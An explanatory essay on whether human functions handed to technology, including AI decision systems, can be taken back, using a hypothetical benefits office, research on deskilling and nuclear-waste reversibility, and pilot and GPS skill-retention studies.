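# Can an outsourced human function be taken back? Reversibility as a test for technological dependence, and for dependence on AI judgement

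## What it means to hand over a human function

People or institutions are technologically dependent when they have given some piece of work to a technology and would now struggle without it. Drivers rely on satellite navigation to find their way, shopkeepers rely on tills to add up, and some offices now rely on AI systems for decisions that somebody used to make after reading a file. People can reverse some of these handovers in an afternoon, but others only slowly, at great cost, or not at all, and it is often hard to tell beforehand which kind they are making.

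### A benefits office after three years

In a hypothetical regional office, sixty caseworkers used to decide housing benefit claims. They read the payslips, tenancy papers and bank statements, rang the claimant when something looked wrong, and ruled on whether the person qualified. Then the office bought an AI system that takes in the same documents and returns a decision with reasons. The caseworkers checked every decision for the first few months, found few errors, and stopped checking. When caseworkers left, the office replaced only some of them.

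Three years later it has twenty-five caseworkers. Nine of them joined after the switch and have never decided a claim from the file alone; they scan documents and answer the phone. The six-week course on the eligibility rules no longer runs, and the staff manual predates two changes in the law. Two of the longer-serving caseworkers still work through appeals from the beginning, on paper. The supplier's contract is up for renewal, and the director asks whether the staff could take the work back.

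Somebody at the meeting says that of course they could, since they did it for years. According to *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, organisations that remove a system often assume that the human ability will return by itself. The paper calls the loss that remains "capability debris". Whether the person at the meeting is right depends on exactly what the director was asking, so a few terms need to be defined first.

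A *function* is a piece of work that has to be done, and it stays the same whoever or whatever does it. Here, the function is deciding whether a claimant qualifies. *Capacity* is the ability of a person, an organisation or a society to perform the function without the technology. The number of claims the office processes each day doesn't measure capacity, because the office processes them with the system running.

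*Delegation* means letting a technology or another party perform a function that one could perform, or could learn to perform. A patient with a pacemaker relies on it completely but has delegated nothing, since nobody can learn to pace a heart by hand. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to AI agents and to people, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) hold that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome. In the benefits office, the system was only making suggestions as long as caseworkers checked each decision. When they stopped checking, the authority to decide claims passed to the system, though nobody announced the change and no document records it.

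*Dependence* is the state in which losing the technology would leave the function undone or done much worse. In its first month with the system, the office delegated claims but did not depend on the system, because the sixty people who had been deciding claims could easily have gone back to doing so. Now it does depend on the system, and only partly because staff have forgotten things. The twenty-five people who remain could not do the work of sixty even if they remembered everything. Claimants have also grown used to getting an answer the same day, where the old office took a month, so a return to the old pace would count as "much worse" even if nobody's skill had slipped. The office would therefore still be dependent even if tests showed that its caseworkers were as skilled as ever.

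### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

The sixteen veterans face *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The nine newcomers face *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because the technology already does the work. Both terms are now common in writing on medical training. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) defines them in similar terms and adds a third failure, *mis-skilling*, in which the learner picks up a flawed competency that passes for the real one. A newcomer at the benefits office who learned the rules from the system's stated reasons, including the wrong ones, would be an example, and would probably tell the director with confidence that the staff could take the work back.

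Deskilling also has an older sense, in which a task comes to require less skill than before. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins from this sense. By that definition, the caseworker's job was deskilled on the day the system arrived, though the caseworkers themselves had not yet lost any skill. The two senses are easy to confuse, but only the loss of skill in people bears directly on whether anyone could resume the work. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), which argues that AI safety research has neglected harms of this sort, describes deskilling as partial atrophy over time, with no fixed end point at which the skill is gone.

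*Cognitive offloading* is the use of an outside aid to reduce mental work. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give calculators and satellite navigation as everyday examples. Offloading may or may not lead to deskilling or never-skilling, and some of it, such as writing a shopping list, worries nobody. Some writers want a separate word for the more worrying cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reserves "offloading" for routine retrieval and administrative tasks, and uses "cognitive outsourcing" when a trainee hands over the clinical reasoning itself. In the benefits office, having software total a bank statement would be offloading, while having it decide whether a claimant who sleeps at her sister's flat four nights a week belongs to her sister's household would be outsourcing. In the broader usage of Cash and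 colleagues, both are offloading.

How much a person risks by offloading depends on what they could do beforehand. A bookkeeper in her fifties who learned long division at school but has used a calculator ever since can still do the work if it breaks, though slowly and with a slip or two. Chalkidis and Søgaard use the same sort of case, an adult already familiar with arithmetic, as their example of offloading with little or no downside. A child who has had a calculator since his first mathematics lesson and never learned to work without one has no method to fall back on when it breaks.

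The two also differ while the calculator is working. If the bookkeeper types 4,180 where she meant 418, the total looks wrong to her because she has a rough idea of what it should be. The child, making the same mistake, copies the total down. So carrying on without the tool and catching errors in using it both depend on having learned the skill first.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws the same contrast between an experienced surgeon and a trainee. The surgeon can treat an AI recommendation as a second opinion and test it against years of cases. The trainee may use the recommendation as the framework for their reasoning, and become very good at verifying answers without learning to produce one. An editorial on medical training, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, disputes the comparison with calculators. It describes the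 1960s fear that calculators would ruin schoolchildren's grasp of mathematics, and argues that the resemblance to today's worries is superficial. The calculator example is useful here for distinguishing two situations, but it does not show that clinical reasoning, or judging benefit claims, works like arithmetic.

### Person, organisation, society

The discussion so far has been about the capacity of individuals. But the director asked whether *the staff* could take the work back, and an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of what its members know.

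Before the switch, one caseworker in the office understood farm incomes, another knew the residence rules for recent immigrants, and everybody knew whom to ask. Psychologists call this transactive memory, in which a group divides up knowledge and keeps track of who has what. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) uses this idea, and the related one of a collective mind, to explain why AI tools that help people one at a time may do little for what a group can do together. If the farm-income and immigration specialists both retire, the office can no longer decide claims that require their knowledge, even though neither specialist has lost any skill.

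*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) gives a fuller list of what an organisation's capability includes beyond finishing tasks: diagnosing failures nobody has seen before, reading ambiguous signals, understanding the history of its own systems, adapting under pressure, and training the next generation. The benefits office gave up training the next generation when it dropped its induction course. It could perhaps still rely on its veterans to get through a two-week outage. In fifteen years it could not, even if every veteran had kept their skill until the day they left, because nobody would have been trained to replace them.

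A society's capacity also includes the other benefits offices, the colleges that teach welfare law, the retired caseworkers, the textbooks, and whatever equipment the work needs. Capacity can differ greatly between these levels, as it does for making bread flour. Most people could not turn a sack of wheat into flour fit for a loaf, because they have no mill and don't know how to clean the grain or separate the bran. Many bakeries could not do it either. Society can, because some firms run mills, some engineers build and repair them, and millers train other millers. Few people worry that individuals almost entirely lack this capacity.

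An office may also lose a skill that a retired caseworker or the office in the next county still has. It can then take the work back by hiring the caseworker or borrowing a trainer from the neighbouring office. This stops being possible if every benefits office in the country buys a similar system within the same few years, each assuming that the others will keep the old skills. An answer to the director's question therefore has to specify the level it applies to. The staff may be unable to take the work back while others in the country still could, which is much less alarming than if nobody could.

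### What could make a function core

Losing the ability to mill flour at home seems harmless, but losing the ability to judge a claim seems less so, perhaps because little else in a household depends on milling, whereas many other tasks depend on judging claims. A *core function* is one on which many others depend, including the ability to notice and correct mistakes. In the benefits office, people need to be able to judge a claim in order to hear appeals, train newcomers, investigate fraud, advise the ministry on how a new rule will work, and check whether the AI system is getting claims right. People can tell when bread is bad, but anyone who cannot work through a claim file will struggle to tell a wrongly refused claim from a rightly refused one.

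When clinicians let a system recall, rank or detect on their behalf, they are offloading an operation. When they also stop judging for themselves whether its output is accurate and fits the case, Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls it metacognitive offloading, metacognition being the monitoring of one's own thinking. The caseworkers did this when they stopped checking. Similarly, *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, treats deciding when to delegate and when to decide for oneself as a professional skill that can wear away. An office without that skill would have trouble even framing the director's question.

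Others draw the boundary according to what matters to a human life. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, thinks that the disappearance of basket-weaving or even coding may be innocuous, since skills have always become obsolete and freed people for other things. She argues that we should always worry about the decline of a few core human capacities: to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to exercise the will. By "capacities" she means broad human powers, closer to virtues than to the ability to perform one particular function. On her view of flourishing, exercising these powers is part of what makes a life good, so losing them would be bad even if the machines never failed. Ess (2025), in an essay on human traits in the age of AI, offers a similar list that includes the capacity to learn. People would need that capacity to recover any lost skill.

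*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) tries to explain why using a pocket calculator seems fine but having a language model write one's first academic essay does not. It bases the distinction on individual or collective autonomy. It defines fundamental skills as the general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime, the capacities that communities need for democratic decision-making, and those that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. The last criterion seems the weakest. People disagree about what AI can simulate, the answer may change, and if a system really cannot do something, that inability is a simpler reason not to hand it over.

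These tests can give different results for the same function. Judging housing claims is core for the office, since most of its other work depends on it. It is much less clearly core for a human life, since most people live well without learning the rules. Cash and colleagues would presumably class it as a skill, which is learned for a particular task, rather than a basic cognitive ability such as working memory, which underlies many skills. Under the fundamental skills approach, it might or might not count as fundamental, depending on how much of it one sees as applying rules and how much as weighing one person's need.

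Some people doubt that any of these tests draws the line in the right place. The "extended mind" view, which Chalkidis and Søgaard trace to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, holds that a tool someone reliably draws on can become part of that person's cognitive system. On this view, asking what people can do *without* the tool is a bit like asking how well they reason with part of the brain removed. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) takes a related position. It locates the risk in unstructured delegation rather than in deskilling itself, and rejects a simple choice between preserving old practices and replacing them. Yet it also warns that AI automates the integrative reasoning underneath expertise, and that independent judgement could become prohibitively difficult to reclaim. An obvious reply to the extended-mind view is that a supplier can withdraw a software licence but not part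 of someone's brain. Still, the doubt has some historical support. Ferdman recalls that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would weaken memory. Anyone who accepted that warning would have seen memory as a core function, but most readers since have thought that writing was worth the loss.

### The question in two parts

The director's question contains two that are easily confused. The first is whether the office can undo the handover. This concerns *reversibility*, the ability to stop using a technology and undo its unwanted results, which comes in degrees of time, cost and completeness. It is largely a matter of fact, and in principle the office could find out by trying. The second is how much the answer should count in deciding whether to delegate or continue delegating. A trial run could not settle this, because it also depends on how good the decisions are with and without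 the system, who bears the consequences of errors, and what else the staff could be doing.

Whether a function can be taken back is a separate question from whether it should have been handed over. Most households could not go back to milling their own flour and have no reason to want to. An office might be able to switch its system off tomorrow without trouble and still have good reason to wish it had never bought it, for instance if the system wrongly refused disabled claimants and some of them lost their homes before anybody noticed.

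## What makes a technology or a delegation reversible

The director of the benefits office could switch the AI system off within hours, but the office would still be short of trained caseworkers, and nobody would have checked most of the past three years' decisions. Reversing a handover therefore takes more than stopping it, and work on the ethics of nuclear power gives a useful account of what else is needed.

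In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, because laboratory tests cannot reveal everything that will happen once people live with it. Those running the experiment may learn that it should end, so Bergen counts a technology as reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes.

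These outcomes may be material, such as spent reactor fuel, or institutional, such as a government agency whose budget depends on promoting reactors. They may also be symbolic, meaning ideas and values that grow up around a technology. After the war, for example, French officials presented nuclear power as a way to restore the "radiance" of France.

Bergen drew the two conditions from the nuclear histories of the United States, France and India. In the United States, safety rules raised costs, opponents gained new ways to go to court, and expansion had stopped by the end of the 1970s. But the existing plants kept running and the waste stayed where it was, so the country had undone little of what it had already built. France continued its nuclear programme but undid an earlier choice of reactor. In the 1960s and 1970s its state electricity company replaced a type suited to plutonium production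 with one suited to power generation. India neither stopped nor undid its programme, partly because secrecy and centralised authority gave critics few means to challenge it.

Because the same kind of machine had such different outcomes, Bergen defines reversibility by what people in a particular setting can do, rather than as a property of the machine. The same holds for software. A neighbouring benefits office could find an identical system far easier to give up if it had kept its training course.

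### Burying nuclear waste

Bergen's main test case is geological disposal, which most countries with nuclear power favour for their most dangerous waste. This waste stays hazardous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on how a country treats its fuel. Engineers turn liquid waste into a solid such as glass, then pack it or the spent fuel into canisters. They place the canisters hundreds of metres down in stable rock, surrounded by clay and other barriers. The repository is meant to stay safe after closure without anyone looking after it, because its designers do not want to rely on any institution lasting thousands of years.

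A 1957 report by the US National Research Council, which did much to establish the idea of burying nuclear waste, recommended disposing of it without concern for its recovery. Later planners were more cautious. In 2011 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body, published a scheme that distinguishes reversibility from retrievability, which Bergen examines in a paper on the case. *Reversibility*, in the agency's narrower sense, is the ability in principle to change earlier decisions as a repository goes ahead step by step, for example by abandoning a half-dug site. *Retrievability* is the ability in principle to get the waste back out once it is in place, for example to remove a faulty canister.

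Both abilities decline as the work proceeds. Each decision leads to actions that a later government would also have to undo, so changing course gets harder with every step. Crews seal the packages in place and fill in the tunnels behind them, so retrieving a canister eventually means digging the repository out again. After final closure, perhaps a hundred years after the first canister goes in, neither changing course nor retrieving a canister is realistic.

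The agency gives several reasons for keeping these options open in the meantime. Future generations might want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or they might invent ways to make the waste less harmful. The repository might perform worse than expected. Public attitudes might change, and people may also accept a repository more readily if they know it can be reopened. Bergen discusses an objection by another scholar, Barthe, that the reasons for retrieving the waste grow stronger over the same period in which retrieving it becomes harder. New treatment methods will probably take a long time to develop, and predictions about a repository become less certain the further ahead they reach.

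The scheme covers how to carry out disposal step by step, on the assumption that disposal is the right technology. Bergen's ability to stop is more demanding, because it requires that a responsible authority could switch to something else altogether if problems arose.

### How a choice becomes hard to leave

Bergen answers that with *path dependence*, a theory that the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David developed. A process is path-dependent when its history determines where it can go next. In Arthur's account, it begins with a period in which events could have gone otherwise and continues with *increasing returns*, meaning that each adoption makes the next one more attractive. This can happen because unit costs fall with volume, makers and users learn from experience, people expect others to adopt the same thing, or the technology becomes more useful as more people have it. David's well-known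 and much disputed example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learn the layout that manufacturers build, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep building it.

*Lock-in* is the state in which switching away is possible in principle but would take too much money or effort for anyone to choose it. It can result from many small decisions, which David calls micro-level irreversibilities. Each takes some money or effort to undo, and they become much harder to undo when reversing one requires reversing others.

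To train caseworkers again, the benefits office would have to restore several things together. Reviving the training course might cost £40,000, which most directors could find. But the trainees would also need files to practise on, and the office redesigned its application form so that the system could read it. They would need desks, and the office gave up a floor of its building when the caseworkers left. They would also need experienced colleagues to check their work, and those colleagues are busy with appeals. Each item is affordable on its own but useless without the rest, so a director who considers reviving the course every year may sensibly decline each time.

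Bergen finds a similar accumulation in the history of American waste policy. After the 1957 report, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the nuclear industry committed to disposal, and research money followed. A proposed site at Lyons, Kansas, failed within two years for technical and political reasons, and the commission looked for other sites. It also proposed accessible storage at the surface, but opponents feared that cheap temporary storage would become permanent, and the proposal was abandoned in 1975. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred reprocessing, the extraction of reusable material from spent fuel. Repositories would now have to take the fuel whole, which meant more waste that stayed hazardous for longer, so the search for a permanent solution grew more urgent. Congress made disposal national policy in 1982 and narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain, Nevada, in 1987. The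 Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but disposal remained the preferred option.

Bergen argues that commitment is enough to lock in a technology, even though the country has never managed to open a civil repository. Regulations, research programmes and shared assumptions can keep people working towards a technology that does not yet exist.

A harder objection is that a country would also keep returning to disposal if disposal were simply the best option. Bergen concedes that nobody can prove what officials would have done if they'd had a better alternative. He answers that alternatives are underdeveloped partly because disposal got the money and attention, and that what counts as "best" reflects an early decision to put safety and containment first. These arguments make lock-in plausible but don't establish it, and safety is a reasonable priority for nuclear waste regardless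 of how it became one.

### What counts as undoing

Bergen ranks practical ways of undoing harm by how closely they resemble going back in time and starting again. *Remediation*, the closest, removes the source of the problem and lets the system recover by itself, as when a factory stops discharging into a lake and the water clears. *Reconstruction* also removes the source, but people then have to rebuild what was there, for instance by dredging the lake and restocking it with fish. *Containment* leaves the source in place and shields people from it, as when engineers cap the poisoned mud. *Compensation* pays the people harmed, such as the lake's fishermen, because nothing better is available. Bergen wants designers to exhaust remediation and reconstruction before they turn to containment or compensation.

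Geological disposal only contains radioactive waste. Decay eventually makes the waste harmless, but it takes so long that Bergen doesn't count it as something people do. Partitioning and transmutation, an alternative under development, would separate out long-lived elements and convert them into shorter-lived ones. In theory, this could cut the hazardous period to between 500 and 1,000 years. By the time it worked at scale, however, many repositories might be closed, and waste locked into glass would be difficult to process even if somebody dug it up. Bergen concludes that disposal is practically irreversible, because the United States would struggle to switch away from it and because it blocks better ways of undoing the danger.

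He doesn't conclude that countries should reject it, because safety, justice and feasibility also matter. He grants that perfect containment might be as safe as eliminating the waste, though less reversible.

His thesis also describes three dilemmas for anyone who wants more reversibility. The internal dilemma is that the two abilities can conflict. Transmutation would help people undo the danger from waste, but it needs such expensive and complex infrastructure that it might be at least as hard to stop using. The practical dilemma is that technologies must be stable to work. Caseworkers would have little reason to learn a system properly if they expected the office to drop it any week, but the more their work comes to depend on it, the harder it is to remove. The ethical dilemma, which Bergen derives from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, is that people need technology to help others, but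 any technology will fail some of those others, and people must be willing to change it in response to their complaints. He knows of no formula for weighing that help against openness to change. In his view, some reversibility is desirable and feasible, but complete reversibility is neither, and he leaves open how much weight reversibility should carry against other values.

### Irreversibility, harm, dependence and lock-in

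These four often occur together, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. If the benefits office underpays everyone by £5 for a month, it causes a harm that it can fully reverse by sending the money. The loss of home milling is irreversible but mostly harmless.

Dependence is about what would happen if the technology disappeared today, while reversibility is about what people could do without it, given time. An office may depend heavily on a system and still be able to leave it if it has a tested plan to retrain its staff in six months. On Bergen's reading, American waste policy has lock-in without this kind of dependence, because the country did not rely on any civil repository, yet officials could not readily turn to something else.

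Lock-in also differs from the strongest kind of irreversibility, such as when a person dies after losing their home. Nothing can undo that death, but a crisis, a new law or a large subsidy can break lock-in, because the obstacle is the cost of switching and who will pay it. Bergen calls a locked-in technology practically irreversible, which is fair as long as "practically" means that reversal is very difficult rather than impossible.

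### Is every choice irreversible?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic difficulty in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Time runs in one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. A claimant who waited six weeks for her rent money never gets those weeks back, even if the office pays her with interest. If that makes the delay irreversible, then everything that takes time is irreversible, and the word no longer helps us decide which technologies to be careful with.

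Because of this difficulty, Sunstein looks for narrower meanings of irreversibility. One is about option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The other is about losses that are different in kind, even unique, so that nothing else makes up for them. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both meanings to medicine and public health.

Another reply is that reversibility comes in degrees of time, cost and completeness. Losing a printed form and losing a profession both happen in time, but an office can replace the form by the afternoon, for a few pounds and with nothing missing. Bergen's ranking of remediation above compensation is similar, since he admits at the outset that nothing can be undone perfectly and asks how close people can get.

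The reply deals with the lunches and train journeys, but it works less well for completeness, because that depends on what people think they have lost. A payment of £900 with interest comes close to a complete remedy if the claimant lost £900, but restores rather little if she lost the flat in which her children grew up. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when what can be done is not enough. Measurement cannot settle what "enough" means here, and Sunstein adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a remedy is enough.

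We also should not average the three measures into one score. Paying the claimant off is fast, fairly cheap and incomplete, while finding her a comparable flat nearby might take two years but restore much more. It is still useful to speak of degrees of reversibility, as long as we first specify what has to come back, how good it has to be, and by when.

### Four questions for a delegated function

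Bergen's conditions need some adapting to fit a function like deciding claims. His four ways of undoing apply to material consequences, chiefly the risks of waste, and he acknowledges that institutional and symbolic outcomes would need their own strategies. Removing an AI system also does not by itself teach a newcomer to judge a claim, whereas removing a source of pollution usually helps a lake. Undoing a delegation therefore has to address both the skill people have lost and the decisions the technology made while they were losing it.

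Bergen also leaves open who should be able to do the stopping and undoing. For waste disposal he assumes an authorised body. He doubts that this suits technologies without central control, such as nanoparticles or genetically modified seeds, and the same doubt applies to a tool that thousands of offices adopt separately. With these additions, his two conditions become four questions:

1. Can people stop using the technology?
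2. Can they rebuild the capacity to perform the function without it?
3. Can they correct the decisions made in the meantime?
4. Is anyone both able and willing to do these things?

The benefits office could stop using the system by not renewing its contract, but too few caseworkers remain to decide the claims that would keep arriving. It is more useful to ask whether the office could stop without leaving claimants unpaid. It might manage this by running the system for another year while staff took over one type of claim at a time.

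Whether the office can rebuild the capacity depends on its goal and on how much outside help it can get. It could aim to return to sixty caseworkers who decide each claim within a month or, far more cheaply, to keep enough skilled people to get through a two-month failure.

Suppose the system misread the rule about people who sleep in two homes and wrongly refused 340 of them over three years. To correct the refusals, the office would need the original documents, current addresses, and somebody who could apply the rule correctly. The two veterans who still work through appeals on paper could do it. At three files a day each, they would need about 57 working days, during which they would hear no appeals and train no newcomers. The office would therefore have to divide the same two people's time between correcting the mistakes and rebuilding the capacity. If they retire first, the office cannot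 reliably correct the refusals without outside help, even though every document is still on file.

The people able to take a function back may also differ from those willing to do it. The director can end the contract but has promised the ministry same-day decisions. The veterans want the work back but have no say over the budget. The ministry could pay for the transition but has already counted the saved salaries. Bergen's advice for avoiding lock-in addresses this kind of stalemate: keeping alternatives in working order, preventing supporters of the technology from holding all the money and information, and letting outsiders criticise it. In the office, this could mean that somebody other than the supplier and the director regularly sees how often the system is wrong.

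### Solar geoengineering

Hofbauer (2024), in *Governing Prometheus*, considers stratospheric aerosol injection, a technology that would be dangerous to stop. Aircraft would spray reflective particles high into the atmosphere to cool the planet by sending some sunlight back into space. Stopping would be physically simple, because the aircraft could stay on the ground. But if greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming that the particles had been masking would return fast. Researchers call this *termination shock*. The risk of it could keep people from stopping even after they had found the side effects unacceptable.

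Here the function is holding the temperature down, and the capacity to do that without aerosols lies largely in cutting emissions and removing carbon dioxide from the air. A central worry for Hofbauer is that even research into the technology might weaken support for cutting emissions. If it did, the world would be neglecting what it needs to stop safely, much as the benefits office let its training course lapse. Correcting past effects would also be difficult, since scientists can hardly predict how spraying would alter rainfall in a given region. Hofbauer also finds no existing institutions built to guide deliberate management of the climate, which leaves open who would do any of this.

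So the four questions identify what is troubling about the technology. But Hofbauer mainly argues that the answers cannot guide action until somebody specifies which values should be recoverable. Keeping every future open would also keep harmful ones open. Countries write human rights into constitutions to make them hard to take away. The contraceptive pill helped loosen patriarchal control over women's sexuality, and he sees no reason to want that change to be reversible.

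Bergen partly meets this objection by asking only for the ability to undo *undesirable* outcomes. But a technology can change what people desire. Staff who have only known same-day answers may see the old month-long wait as undesirable, even if it gave caseworkers time to ring people and sort out misunderstandings. A society that had managed its climate for fifty years might likewise see leaving the climate alone as neglect. People who judge an outcome after the change do so partly by standards they acquired because of it. Their judgement may still be right, but this is a reason to write down beforehand what would count as failure.

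Hofbauer also tentatively suggests that some technologies are easier to reverse because they fit into existing arrangements. Self-driving cars would enter a world that already has roads, insurers and traffic law, and those institutions adapt slowly enough to leave time for debate, whereas nothing comparable exists for managing sunlight. This seems doubtful, because small switching costs also build up as institutions slowly adapt, and Hofbauer's own example of cities designed around the car shows how hard a familiar technology can be to remove. The benefits office bought software for a job it already did, and nobody thought the change was momentous.

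### Nuclear disarmament

Many people hope that nuclear disarmament, unlike the outsourcing of a human function, will be hard to reverse. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, asks how a state could give up its weapons so thoroughly that it would be unlikely to build them again. Reversible disarmament would count as weak because the aim is to destroy a capacity.

Ritchie builds on earlier research that places disarmament on a spectrum according to how costly and difficult rearming would be. At one end, a state has dismantled its weapons but kept everything else, including the warhead components. At the other, it has given up both the weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie extends the spectrum because a state with nuclear submarines or a mature civil nuclear industry could rearm more easily than one without. A lost capacity may be easier to recover if people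 still practise something close to it.

Still, Ritchie does not expect total irreversibility, even when people are trying to achieve it. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do it, so the realistic goal is "adequate" irreversibility. Bergen considers complete reversibility out of reach too. Together, these views give some support to treating reversibility as a matter of degree.

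Ritchie argues that how lasting disarmament is depends on both capacity, which includes materials, expertise and facilities, and intent. Intent depends on what people think the weapons mean, and a strong enough stigma can make a return to them hard to imagine. He gives the example of slavery, which a country like Britain could make legitimate again only through enormous social change. For delegation, this means that people may remain able to do a task for years after everyone has stopped considering taking it back.

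He also describes how a capacity declines. A weapons programme combines materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. In *weak decline*, a term he takes from research on abandoned technologies, people stop making or using the technology, but these elements remain and somebody can reconnect them fairly easily. In *strong decline*, the elements themselves have decayed, and both the equipment and the people who knew how to use it are gone. *Tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down, is especially vulnerable. It fades when practice stops and experts retire, and successors then have to reinvent it through experience.

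No established nuclear-armed state has yet disarmed, although South Africa comes close, so Ritchie calls his analysis speculative. His main evidence comes from the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, a nuclear career became less attractive to military officers, and the weapons laboratories lost people with practical experience. Critics complained of "structural disarmament". The capacity eroded even though the government was still committed to a large arsenal, and the government eventually acted to keep weak decline from becoming strong.

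## Skills and know-how lost to earlier technologies, and what recovery took

People lost skills to machines long before AI, and they have sometimes regained them. A few of these cases are documented well enough to show how long recovery took and what it required.

A skill can be lost in five stages. First, people who have it stop practising and get worse. Newcomers then stop learning it. Third, the people who could teach it retire or die. Fourth, the know-how that nobody wrote down goes with them, and somebody scraps the equipment. Finally, the surrounding work changes until it has no place for anyone doing the job the old way. The stages can overlap. In the benefits office, for example, the veterans are out of practice, the newcomers never learned, and the new application form suits the software better than it suits a caseworker.

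### What individuals forget

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the first stage in "Ironies of Automation", her 1983 essay on supervising automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine running, because something unusual has gone wrong, yet the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running older plants by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would almost never have to step in.

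Research on relearning is more encouraging, because people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. In experiments published in 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed how long he took to relearn them. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month he still saved about a fifth. He tested only himself, and memorising syllables is much simpler than practising a trade, but later researchers have found similar savings in many tasks. A caseworker who once knew the rules but fails a test on them the day the system breaks might therefore be competent again in weeks, while a colleague who never learned them would need the whole course.

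How much people forget depends on the kind of skill, and airline pilots provide some of the best evidence. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

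Airline pilots still fly, but automation does much of the work. To see how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots were volunteers who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A copilot who was in on the experiment followed their instructions but gave no advice.

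The pilots' handling of the aircraft was mostly intact. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) off. Even so, with both off during the arrival, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on five.

The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way using radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight computer, something none of them ever practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. They could still operate the equipment, but had trouble working out where they were and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

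The researchers also made one altimeter read wrongly without triggering a warning. All sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but five did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. A benefits caseworker might similarly find a decision odd and still not reopen the file.

In the study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that watching the computer closely maintains navigation skills, but some pilots may be both more attentive and better at navigating. The study does not show that any individual pilot got worse, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation.

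Hand-flying skills do decline somewhat without regular practice. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school. These results conflict less with the 747 study than they appear to, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged deviations of any size.

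An earlier experiment suggests the difference can matter in practice. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found that seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the deviations allowed in a licence test, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made about three landings in the previous month and the first officers about seventeen. But the captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of practice. The 2016 study partly addressed this by testing captains and first officers from both fleets.

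Pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had also rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified. This is a reason to doubt the person in the benefits office who said that of course the staff could take the work back.

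In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The notice was advisory and set no minimum number of hours. The 747 results suggest that such practice helps only with the skills it exercises. Pilots who steer by hand while the computer chooses the route get no practice at navigating, which fades faster than steering.

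The evidence on satellite navigation in cars is weaker. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, participants learned which paths led to hidden objects. They then saw the paths in new pairings, which led to mistakes if they had memorised turns instead of the layout. Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first such test. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores.

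Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second test with re-paired paths (a correlation of −0.68) and at drawing a map of the other maze. But GPS use had no relationship with decline on the first test with re-paired paths. With so few people, the −0.68 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of −0.91 to −0.10.

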